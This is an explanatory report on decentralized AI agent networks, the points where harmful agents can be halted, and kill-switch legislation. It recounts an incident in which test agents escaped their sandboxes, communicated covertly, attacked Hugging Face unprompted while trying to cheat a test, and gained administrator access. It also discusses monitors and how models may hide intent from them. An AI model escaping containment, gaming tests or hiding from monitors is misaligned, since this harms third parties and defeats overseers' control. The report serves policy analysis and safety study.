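# Decentralized AI agent networks and the power to halt harmful agents

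## How agent traffic travels and where it can be stopped

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it act, for example by running code, sending messages or making payments. Agents mostly reach their models, their tools and each other through services that companies run, so those companies can refuse an agent's requests, close an account or switch off a model, and a government can order them to. In a decentralized agent network, agents would find and contact each other directly, with no server that all of them need, and many of the places where somebody could intervene would disappear.

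People disagree about whether that would be good. A control point (many writers say "chokepoint") is a place where one party can block, slow or stop whatever depends on it. Some people want to keep the companies' control points for safety. Others object that they concentrate power and fail badly, and a more pessimistic group expects that no design will allow reliable shutdown.

### What an agent is made of

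*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an agent as a loop. The model plans a step, the software around it (the harness) carries the step out, the result goes back to the model, and the cycle repeats. The study calls the extra code that supplies tools and memory the "scaffold", but in common use "harness" covers both.

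The division of labour between model and harness matters for anyone who wants to stop an agent. Wibowo and Polyzos (2025) point out in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* that a language model reached through a programming interface remembers nothing between calls. The harness holds the memory, the instructions and the record of what the agent has done. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida quoted by USA Today, compares the model to an actor and the harness to the stage and script. If OpenAI cuts the connection, he says, the harness can call Anthropic, then a private cloud model, then a Chinese one. He puts a harness at 20 to 30 lines of code, though he must mean a bare one. Reid and colleagues note that more sophisticated harnesses draw more capability out of the same model, so an operator who has to start again with a few lines may lose some capability.

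An agent also needs computing power, credentials and money. The harness and the model each have to run on some machine. A company may serve the model from its own data centres, or the operator may run an open-weight model. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and its maker cannot recall them. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that other services accept as proof that the agent may act. Money pays for the servers and the model calls. Whoever supplies one of these can usually withdraw it, so an operator who owns the hardware and runs an open-weight model is harder to stop than one who rents everything.

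### Protocols and registries

A protocol is an agreed format for messages. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* compares it to USB-C, a single connector that replaces many different cables. The agent's side sends a request to an MCP server, a program that provides access to a resource such as a database or calendar, and the server sends back a result.

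Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, lets one agent hand work to another. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, reduces it to four objects: a card that describes an agent and how to reach it, a task that serves as the unit of work, messages exchanged about the task, and an artifact that the task produces. The delegating agent sees the card, a task number and a status such as "working" or "completed", but never the other agent's model, tools or plan.

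Agents also have to find each other, and registries help them do so. The Model Context Protocol (2025) project launched an official registry in September 2025 as a central catalogue of public MCP servers, which companies can use to build their own catalogues. An A2A agent can instead publish its card at a fixed address on its own website.

MCP and A2A traffic may or may not pass through an intermediary company's systems. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), the same MCP messages can travel to a program on the agent's own machine, over the web, or over any other two-way channel. Over the web, the sender copies some details of each request into headers so that intermediaries can inspect and route it without opening the body. Messages to a local program pass through no intermediary. For A2A, Google Cloud's *Call an agent using its registry A2A endpoint* documents a set-up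 in which a developer finds an agent in Google's registry and calls it through a Google proxy, and needs permissions in Google's system for both steps. But a developer can also write the other agent's address into a configuration file without using a registry, as the A2A Project's *Agent discovery* page explains.

It is more useful to distinguish between types of network than between protocols. In a platform-mediated network, agents' traffic passes through services run by identifiable companies. In a peer-to-peer network, members connect directly to each other. Some projects aim to be peer-to-peer from the start. *A survey of agent interoperability protocols* (2025) lists the Agent Network Protocol as peer-to-peer, with identities that need no central issuer, and *AgentHub* (2025) describes the NANDA Index as a peer-to-peer index of agents. However, agents on the Agent Network Protocol find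 each other through a search engine, and its operator can leave agents out.

It is unclear how much of this traffic exists yet. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) claims that the protocol is in production use in supply chains, finance and mobile platforms, and that more than 150 organizations support it. The foundation hosts A2A and has an interest in its success. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies and found in mid-2026 that firms rarely connected agents to each other on purpose, except for coding agents that start their own helpers.

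### One fraud campaign on two networks

Suppose an operator sets an agent to send fake invoices to small businesses. The agent has to write the invoices, find recipients, get the text translated, send the invoices and collect the money.

On a platform-mediated network, the harness first sends a hosted model a prompt to write an invoice. The model company receives the prompt, so it can notice the pattern, refuse the request, or close the account. The harness and the victim list remain on the operator's rented server, where the operator can use them with another company's model. The cloud company that rents out the server knows who pays for it and how much traffic it carries, but usually not what its programs are doing. It can switch the machine off, but this doesn't affect a copy on another company's machine.

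To look up names, the agent picks an MCP server from a registry. The registry's maintainers see the listing but not the calls. They can remove the listing if they learn that the tool serves fraudsters. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Moderation Policy*, they do this by marking the entry "deleted". Its description normally stays readable, and other catalogues can choose whether to remove it too. The tool still works for anyone who has its address. For the translation, the agent delegates to a second agent through a platform's proxy. The platform can withdraw permission for further calls, but the fraudster keeps the translations already delivered. The second agent's owner sees an invoice to translate, which looks like ordinary business.

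The agent then sends the invoices. An email company that sees the volume and the complaints can suspend the mailbox, but it can't easily undo what people have already read. The bank that receives the payments can freeze the account, but the agent goes on sending invoices until someone notices that the money has stopped.

If the same campaign runs peer to peer, the operator downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home, so no model company receives the prompts. To stop the writing, somebody has to find and seize that machine or get the internet provider to disconnect it, and a second copy elsewhere would keep running. The lookup tool runs on the same machine, so outsiders have no calls to inspect, though it may still need data from websites that can block it. The agent learns the translator's address from other peers. An internet provider can see that two machines are exchanging encrypted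 data and can disconnect its own customer, but the other peers stay connected. The translator's owner is the only outsider who can read the text, and if that owner refuses the job, the agent offers it to someone else.

The peer-to-peer design changes the last two steps, email delivery and payment, the least. The victims still have ordinary mailboxes, and their email companies can filter the invoices. Payment in cryptocurrency bypasses the bank, but an exchange may see and freeze the money when the operator converts it into pounds or dollars. Either block costs the fraudster income but leaves every agent running. The design has removed the parties best placed to see the fraud being prepared, so those that remain can act only when the invoices or payments reach them.

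Real systems will often mix the two. If an agent talks to its peers directly but rents a hosted model, the model company can still cut off its access to the model.

### The kinds of halt

USA Today explains that "kill switch" is a catch-all term for very different interventions. They differ in who can carry them out and in what survives them.

| Halt | Who can usually do it | What can keep running |
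|---|---|---|
| Refusing a request | The model company, or the owner of any tool or agent that receives it | The harness, which can rephrase or ask elsewhere |
| Slowing | Any service that meters use | The whole activity, at a lower rate |
| Revoking a credential | Whoever issued the key or token | The agent, with its other credentials |
| Suspending an account | The company that holds the account | The harness, and accounts at other companies |
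| Delisting | A registry's maintainers | The tool or agent, for anyone who has its address |
| Seizing a server | Police or courts, often through the hosting company | Copies on other machines |
| Shutting down a model | The company that serves it | Harnesses that can switch models, and any downloaded copies |

The difficulty of a halt doesn't always match its size. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organization RAND, told the newspaper that a halt inside one building or data centre could be "trivially easy", since someone can pull the plug. But that also stops everything else in the data centre. Shutting down a model has the same drawback on a larger scale, because it cuts off every lawful user along with the fraudster.

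### What a halt needs

Any of these halts needs five things: detection, the right target, authority, technical means and completeness.

Detecting harmful agents requires someone who can see agent activity. A platform can, at least in principle, although Reid and colleagues warn that agents can act faster than human reviewers can read. In an open network, no platform sits between the participants, so nobody has an overall view by default.

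Finding the right target requires tracing an action to a particular agent and then to the person or organization responsible for it. Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, argue that agents working across several systems may not correspond neatly to individual human operators. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers cited by Reid and colleagues found only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. Suspending one account there might stop a lone agent or only a small part of a group with the same principal.

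Authority is the right to order a stop. Within one organization it is clear enough who has it, and between organizations a contract or a platform's terms can supply it. On the open web, there may be no one with that right. A bill that US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026 would let the government order a company to turn off a model. Those who have authority may still not use it. Vermeer argues that a company has little reason to order a stop if doing so would anger customers and failing to do so carries no liability.

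The technical means of stopping agents are weaker than the protocols' terms suggest. MCP and A2A both define ways to cancel work, but the party that requested the work issues the command, and in the fraud case that is the fraudster's own agent. An outsider has to act on something else, such as a server or a credential. Without a central provider in contact with everyone who checks credentials, an issuer has no reliable way to announce that one is no longer valid. Reid and colleagues report that current decentralized systems get around this by making credentials expire quickly, which suits long-running agents poorly.

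A stop is complete when the harmful activity ends, not just one component of it. Nguyen argues that a complete stop has to shut down the harness itself, because a harness can switch models. But a harness is small and can sit anywhere on the internet, often across several computers, so he concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop. He may be right about what a guarantee requires, but his conclusion is a poor guide to ordinary cases, since a harness still needs a machine to run on, working credentials and a way to get paid.

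Delegation makes a complete halt harder. A coordinating agent can start sub-agents, give each a share of the work and wait for results. Each sub-agent then runs its own loop, may have its own credentials, and can take its next step without the coordinator. Reid and colleagues write that if someone terminates only the coordinator, the sub-agents carry on, unseen and unsupervised. In the fraud campaign, the sub-agents would keep sending invoices after the agent that planned the campaign had been shut down.

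Their main remedy is recursive shutdown, in which a coordinator that receives a stop signal passes it to its sub-agents, which pass it on to theirs. This works only if the coordinator can pass on the signal. If someone cuts its power, or its access to a model it needs to do this, the signal may never go out. When the signal goes to another company's agent, the sender also can't be sure it worked. In *Method*, the Google Cloud reference page for A2A's cancel command, Google tells developers to expect no more updates on a cancelled task "if supported". An end to updates doesn't prove that the other agent has stopped the work it delegated, and A2A hides that agent's inner workings from the caller.

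Reid and colleagues therefore add two limits that need no signal: a fixed lifespan, after which a sub-agent shuts itself down, and caps on how many sub-agents can run at once and how much they can consume. A careful company would set both, but a fraudster has no reason to. In the invoice case, the limits would therefore have to come from a supplier, such as a model company that caps the calls each account can make. That cap would not apply to sub-agents running open-weight models on the fraudster's own machines.

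## The case for keeping central control points

People who defend control points mostly argue for something slightly different, a reliable way to shut an AI system down. They include members of the US Congress from both parties, researchers who want governments to be able to halt AI development, and at least one legal scholar. Put together, their argument against networks without control points runs as follows:

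1. Some AI agents will do serious harm.
2. Testing and safeguards will not catch all of them beforehand.
3. The harm grows the longer such an agent runs.
4. A small number of identifiable companies can stop it quickly.
5. A network that does without those companies also does without that stop.

An incident in July 2026 is good evidence for the first three claims but fits the fourth less well. The fifth depends on what else could stop an agent if the companies no longer could.

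### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) counts about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another. They found a way to communicate and reached the open internet, and about 700 of them, without being asked, joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a main reason was that the agents were trying to cheat on the test.

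OpenAI had tried to prevent an escape by running the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with restricted outside access. The agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws in a service they could still reach, which supplied them with software packages. OpenAI had rebuilt that service by 8 July, but the agents got back onto the internet that day.

During these tests, OpenAI had also left off some of its best protections, including the monitors it used on many training runs. It later found that the harness and instructions it uses for ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Better prevention might well have worked here, but the argument for central control points requires only that companies sometimes leave gaps. OpenAI left several, even though it had plenty of money and strong reasons to prevent an escape.

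The damage grew day by day. On 10 July an agent shared 14 working Hugging Face credentials that it had found exposed on the internet. By 11 July agents were running commands on Hugging Face's machines, and by 12 July they had administrator-level access to several of its clusters (groups of linked servers). On 19 July they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own clusters. A halt on 10 July would have prevented nearly all of this. But some harm is immediate. An agent that publishes a stolen file does its damage within seconds, and halting it afterwards can only prevent further harm.

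Hugging Face and OpenAI ended the attack separately. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intruders on its own systems without knowing where they came from. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July, traced the attack to its own agents the next day, and quarantined the weights (the trained parameters) of the research model mainly responsible. That model ran on OpenAI's machines, so the company could always have cut the power. If 700 strangers had been running an open-weight model on their own computers, Hugging Face could still have defended its servers, but no single company could have shut down the attackers.

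However, OpenAI was slow to use its power. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using the improvised message board and some forbidden internet access. When the agents caused an outage in early July, the leaders who handled it did not know how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any point in those seven weeks, but its control point made no difference until somebody recognised what was happening.

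### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires automated monitors to watch all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available written reasoning.

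OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting something. If the monitors find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, whereas in June and July the tests continued despite uncertainty. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors.

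OpenAI believes that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company made this estimate after improving the monitors on the behaviour it was looking for, and a new kind of attack would be harder to spot. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) raises another doubt, reporting that researchers, including some at Anthropic, have found that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what it is trying to do. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI told the magazine that the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to reduce it.

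Only the party that runs a model can monitor it this closely. Members of a peer-to-peer network could run similar monitors on their own machines, but the members who most need monitoring would be the least likely to run them. Central hosting therefore makes harmful agents easier to detect as well as to halt, and in July detection was the bigger problem.

### Stopping an AI that has spread

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) covers what authorities could do in an emergency, including one in which a harmful AI no longer depends on any one company. The paper, by three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, is mostly about a worldwide halt to dangerous AI development, but an appendix lists measures for emergency shutdown.

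Authorities would first try to find the hardware running the AI, for example from its internet address, and switch it off. Tools that recognise AI-written text might help them find it. Shutting it down this way could work if the AI has reached only a few data centres. If many copies are running on home computers or on a botnet (a network of secretly hijacked machines), Barnett and colleagues concede that finding them all may be "effectively impossible".

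Other measures would slow the AI's spread. Cloud companies, financial services and online job platforms could check customers' identities, or at least that they are human, to make it harder for the AI to rent machines, move money or hire people. Defenders could look for software flaws before the AI exploits them, and publicity campaigns could ask people not to cooperate with it. Stock markets, power grids and supply chains would also need circuit breakers, which automatically pause activity when a measured quantity crosses a set limit, so that one failure doesn't set off others.

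Barnett and colleagues think it relatively straightforward to shut down an AI confined to data centres, but they do not know whether anyone could shut down one that has spread across personal computers. They suggest further research into last-resort methods, namely turning off parts of the electrical grid, disabling electronics over a wide area with electromagnetic pulse weapons, and using "pervasive cyber weapons".

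The milder measures mostly depend on companies that can identify a customer or find a machine, and the last-resort measures would hurt vast numbers of people who had nothing to do with the AI. Barnett and colleagues conclude that targeted oversight now could mean less government intrusion later, because controlling dangerous AI after its release would require much more invasive measures, if it were possible at all. People who oppose control points in the name of liberty need to address this argument.

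But the comparison only holds for an AI so dangerous that a government would consider cutting off a city's electricity, which nobody would do over ordinary crime such as fake invoices. For ordinary crime, the realistic alternative to a central stop is to block as much as possible at the mailbox and the bank and put up with the rest.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Perez points out that Congress has never given anyone a general power to order an AI system halted, and that a June 2026 executive order on AI leaves open who may halt a system in use. That same month, the US government used an export-control order to restrict Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.

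The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a 2026 US House bill, would create such a power for the largest AI systems, those developed using computing worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It would apply to a company that runs such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and offers it to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or similar means. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Anyone who runs or supplies a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt.

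These companies would have to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. They would also have 15 days to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security after becoming aware of it. Four kinds of event would count:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down, or interference with it;
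- conduct that a developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- a system's concealment of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take action in proportion to the danger, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would have to consider a graduated scale of measures, including slowing the system, disabling one of its capabilities, moving its users to a backup or earlier version, suspending it and shutting it down. The Secretary would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

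A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and records and, as far as practicable, notify users. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not reply within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

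Lieu, a Democrat, and Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends in January, since he would otherwise have to reintroduce it. The next Congress may be more receptive because Democrats won both chambers in November. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts pressure for safety laws for advanced models, but warns that divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain.

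### What the Act would miss

The Act reaches AI systems through the companies that make large sums from them. Applied to some common arrangements, its definitions give these results:

| System | Would the Act reach it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A large company's hosted model | Yes | It passes both money tests |
| A large agent business built on another company's model | Yes, if it earns $500 million from it | The Act includes products that incorporate a covered system |
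| An open-weight model from a large company | Only the copy that the company hosts | The company can't stop copies on other people's machines |
| A start-up that hosts an open-weight model | No | Too little revenue |
| A model that took less than $100 million of computing to develop | No | It fails the computing test |
| A hobbyist or university running a downloaded model | No | Exempt, and too little revenue |
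| A peer-to-peer network of small operators | No | No member earns enough |

A company that publishes open weights but doesn't host the model may not be covered at all. A court would have to decide whether a download is a "similar mechanism" to a hosted service, and whether a company that only publishes a model "operates" it.

The Secretary would update the definitions every year, considering how companies release their model weights. Lower thresholds could bring the start-up under the Act, but they would do little about thousands of people running copies at home, because the Secretary would have to find each person and send them an order. The Act also seems to give no power over a cloud company that only rents out machines. Perez proposes an emergency power to order interruptions at the cloud level, which could reach a peer-to-peer member who rents a server but not one who owns the hardware.

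The emergency power would not cover most crimes, even those committed with a hosted model. In the invoice fraud described earlier, the agent does what its operator wants, and the losses would probably be far below $100 million. The model company would have to be able to suspend the fraudster's account, but the Secretary could not issue an emergency order.

Broadband Breakfast points to two reasons the Act might not even have covered the Hugging Face incident. The Act covers only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. It also concerns systems that companies offer to others, but the model mainly responsible was for internal use.

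A government lawyer could answer both points, though not conclusively. The Act defines red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find a system's weaknesses) as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, but it does not apply that condition to "other structured testing". On the second point, some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol rather than the internal model, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 that same month. A company facing fines of $20 million a day would certainly contest these arguments. Congress could settle the first point by excluding only tests that stay inside their controlled environment.

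An emergency order would also have had to name a company. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI did not make the connection until 20 July. Between those dates, the Secretary would not have known which company to order to stop.

### Who would decide

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wants to leave the decision with the companies. His AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Kennedy tried to advance the bill on 16 September by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Senator Rand Paul blocked it, arguing that its open-ended requirement could cover search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks instead.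 Kennedy refused because he thought another study could cause more delay.

Kennedy's bill leaves the power to halt agents with companies rather than the government, but companies may have commercial reasons not to use it, the problem Vermeer raised. OpenAI did stop its own agents once it understood what they were doing, and it accepted delays to its research. But those were internal tests, and a company might hesitate longer before cutting off paying customers. Like the House bill, Kennedy's bill as he describes it also does not address downloaded copies.

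Lawmakers elsewhere have also focused on requiring a way to shut systems down and said less about who may use it. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The European Union's AI Act requires a "stop" button or similar procedure for high-risk systems. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. None of them fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when a system may restart.

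### How often anyone stops a harmful AI

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, also tried to measure how often harmful AI systems get stopped. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Two language models from rival companies, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified 1,400 incidents. They recorded what had stopped the system, whether a stop would have been possible and, if not, what was missing. Where their classifications differed, Perez chose between them under rules he had fixed in advance. He set aside 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part.

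In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, nobody stopped the system, and either it kept running or the harm ran its course. In 340 of those, somebody could have stopped it. In the other 632, just over half of all the incidents, nobody had a usable way to stop it. In 506 of these, the technical means existed but nobody had the legal authority to use them or to make others do so. In the other 126, somebody would first have had to build the technology.

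The 241 successful stops support the claim that identifiable companies can intervene. Companies or other private bodies withdrew or suspended the system in 76 cases, and a platform or cloud provider cut it off in 34. Government agencies and courts together stopped another 99. Automatic cut-offs, the nearest thing to a kill switch, stopped only 32.

The pattern reverses for agents. In 30 of the 35 cases where an autonomous system had no usable stop, the missing element was technical, so giving officials legal authority to stop the system would not have been enough. But 23 of those 30 cases involved vehicles or robots, and only six involved software agents, which is far too few to say much about networks of them.

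The legal finding has weaknesses of its own. Perez classified deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps by convention, and he acknowledges that the result depends heavily on this choice. The two models agreed in only about 60% of incidents on whether a stop was feasible. The database also over-represents failures, because a stop that prevents harm quietly is less likely to make the news.

Perez wants a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agentic system at every site where someone could halt it, so that if one stop fails, others remain available. He also wants safeguards in case every stop fails. He does not conclude that one party should hold a master switch. This version of the safety argument is easier to defend because it requires identifiable parties who can intervene, but they need not all answer to the same company or government.

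## The case against central control points

Opponents of central control points doubt that the power to stop agents would stay as widely spread as Perez wants. They expect it to gather in a few companies and in the governments that can give those companies orders. Their case has four parts, and a reader could accept one without the others:

- Whoever holds a control point gains power over everyone who depends on it.
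- The holder will sooner or later use that power for purposes other than safety.
- The control point is a target for attackers, and an accident there stops everything that depends on it.
- Dependence on a few firms leaves defenders and smaller countries with no alternative.

### Power over everyone who depends on a hub

The fullest account of this power comes from research on global finance and communications. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Farrell and Newman ask why global networks that look decentralized allow some states to coerce others. Their answer begins with how networks grow. A service is more useful when other people already use it, so newcomers tend to join whatever is popular, and in time most traffic passes through a few hubs, even if nobody intends this.

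One of their two main examples is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments. A group of European and American banks built it in the 1970s to replace slow and insecure telegrams and telex. In 1977 it served about 500 firms in 22 countries, and by 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. The banks had only wanted more efficient messages, but once almost every large bank used SWIFT, losing access to it became a severe punishment.

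Farrell and Newman describe two ways a state can exploit such a hub. In the chokepoint effect, the state cuts others off from the hub or penalises them for using it. In the panopticon effect, the state collects information from whatever passes through the hub. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's prison design, in which one guard could watch every inmate. To do either, a state needs physical or legal authority over the hub, and domestic laws and institutions that let it give the hub orders. The United States and its allies together had what they needed to use SWIFT in both ways. On the internet, the United States could make technology companies hand over foreigners' data, but in 2019 it had no institution that could make them cut other countries off.

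An agent platform could produce both effects. A company that hosts a popular model receives every prompt its customers' agents send it and the results of their tool use. A payment message shows who paid whom, but an agent's prompts may also show why, and what its owner plans to do next. A government that can compel the company to hand over this data could learn a lot about a foreign ministry or a rival country's firms.

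The US government has also shown that it can cut people off from AI models. Its export-control order of June 2026 blocked the distribution of the Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). So for hosted AI models, the United States now has at least part of the legal power it lacked over the internet in 2019.

Companies can also exploit a hub for their own benefit. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence in terms of any "actor" that gains a bargaining advantage from its position in a network. That would include a platform that shuts out agents built on a competitor's model.

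Open protocols may not prevent this. In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, so that no single company would govern it. In *Why I'm Joining the Agentic AI Foundation*, Gilbert (2026), the foundation's executive director, writes that an "Internet of Agents" is beginning and compares this moment to when cloud computing and mobile technology became infrastructure. But *How to Prevent Open Standards from Getting Captured Again* (2025) quotes a warning from TechCrunch that one company's implementation could become the default because it ships fastest. Jim Zemlin, who heads the Linux Foundation, told TechCrunch that this isn't necessarily bad, because dominance in open-source software comes from merit. He may be right, but SWIFT also displaced telex by being better, and states could still use it against its members.

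Defenders of control points can reply that a hub has little power over anyone who can easily leave. Farrell and Newman themselves note that the oil market is too diverse to have a single point of control. AI models may resemble oil more than SWIFT, since a harness can switch models with little effort. But this reply weakens the safety argument, because if lawful customers can easily switch suppliers, so can a fraudster, and the control point would do little to stop him. A control point that reliably stops harmful agents also gives whoever holds it the power to stop everyone else's agents.

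### Uses beyond safety

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects governments to misuse a power to shut down AI. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he calls a mandated kill switch over any communications technology "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused" and raises concerns about free speech under the First Amendment. He also thinks the government is very unlikely to be able to use the Act quickly enough to stop an intrusion. The article also describes a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which its backers abandoned partly because critics feared it would threaten speech and create a single point of failure.

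The AI Kill Switch Act gives this fear some support. Companies would have to be able to suspend any account that the Secretary of Homeland Security identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or the company's terms of service. The Secretary could order them to do so only after a covered incident, but a later Congress could loosen that condition once companies had built the capability. An order would have no expiry date. Only the company could appeal under the Act, so a business whose agents stopped working would have to rely on its supplier to appeal, or find another law to sue under.

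The sponsors present the power as one for emergencies. The office of Rep. Ted Lieu, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), says the power is aimed at AI systems that can cause catastrophic harm. But only one of the four kinds of covered incident requires anyone to have suffered harm, and an AI system hiding a single action from its monitors could count as such an incident. There is a good safety reason not to require harm, because stopping a system is most useful before it does damage, but this also leaves more to the Secretary's judgement.

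Farrell and Newman describe how, after the attacks of September 2001, the US government used the central place of American companies on the internet for surveillance, although those companies had built their networks to make money. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel eventually found one of the programmes, STELLARWIND, to be illegal, but the government soon replaced it with others. This suggests that legal review can check a new power but may not be enough to contain it.

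The Act's supporters can point to its legal limits. The Secretary would have to consult other officials, keep the response proportionate, and report to Congress on each order. The company would have 60 days to challenge the order in court. No court would have to approve the order beforehand, and a business without working agents could lose a lot during the case, but the government would at least have to give reasons to someone outside the department.

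The supporters' better argument may be that officials would still have power without the Act. The June export controls came before any kill switch law. If Congress rejects the Act, officials could still use whatever other laws they can stretch to fit, which may give them fewer options between a full block and doing nothing. A power that officials could abuse may also still be worth having. Governments can abuse quarantine, for example, but most people would rather limit that power than abolish it. This argument depends on how bad the harm from agents could get, which Thierer rates lower than the sponsors do.

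Thierer also warns of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's minimum and then stop competing to do better. He points out that American law doesn't govern Chinese systems, so the Act could put American developers at a disadvantage. Reason itself compares AI to drones, saying that years of American approvals and paperwork let China take over the drone market.

The drone comparison is loose, because the Act would not make a company seek approval before releasing a model. The false baseline is possible, but OpenAI left some of its best monitors switched off in July, when no such baseline existed, so competition hadn't ensured good practice either. Thierer described the July incident as a system doing what someone had directed it to do, which fits badly with the later finding that nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. His point about Chinese systems is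 harder to answer, because a downloaded Chinese model would keep running after any American order to halt it.

### Attackers and accidents

A failure at a hub can disrupt everyone who depends on it. Farrell and Newman report that about 300 undersea cables carried 97% of intercontinental internet traffic. In 2008 a ship's anchor cut two of them off Egypt and took down much of the internet in the Middle East and South Asia. If most of a country's agents rely on one company's model, a fault in that company's account system could cause a similarly widespread outage.

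An attacker could also cause the failure on purpose. In July, OpenAI's own agents gained administrator access to one of the company's clusters, which suggests that an outsider might one day do the same at an AI company. An intruder who reached the shutdown controls could stop every customer's agents, or disable the controls just before releasing a harmful agent. The records a hub keeps would be worth stealing too. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions this as a reason to use one's own machines to analyse an attack. The company did so, and the attacker's data and the credentials in it never left its systems.

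Safety advocates fairly point out that any company that serves a model can already stop serving it, so a law requiring that ability adds less danger than it seems to. The new risk comes mainly from the channel the government would use to send orders, because someone might forge one. Graduated measures help with accidents, because mistakenly suspending one account does limited damage.

A peer-to-peer network has no central hub, but its members can still share a weakness. If most of them run the same software, one flaw in it exposes them all, and no central company can make them install the fix.

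### Defenders and smaller countries

Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, and the Act's sponsors draw opposite lessons from the July attack. His company first tried to analyze its log of more than 17,000 events from the intrusion with leading commercial AI models. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines, and says that AI agents did in hours what would usually have taken days.

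Delangue told Forlini that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". He argues that attackers already use agents and ignore usage policies, so restrictions on powerful models mostly hold back defenders, especially those outside the biggest companies. He thinks the world is safer when both sides have similar tools.

Delangue didn't answer yes or no when an interviewer asked him on 2 August whether he wanted the kill switch bill, according to CBS News' *Transcript* (2026). He said that concentrating AI capabilities "behind closed doors" is no solution, because these incidents involved models that companies had not released. He would rather require companies to disclose attacks by their agents, including the "agent traces", which record what engineers asked an agent to do and each step it took. The public would learn less under the Act, because it exempts nonpublic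 information in companies' incident reports from freedom of information laws.

Delangue has a commercial interest in this argument. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, and The Next Web quotes him predicting that they will probably "be kings" of a huge market for AI cybersecurity. His company is more restrained in its disclosure, writing that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advising other defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack.

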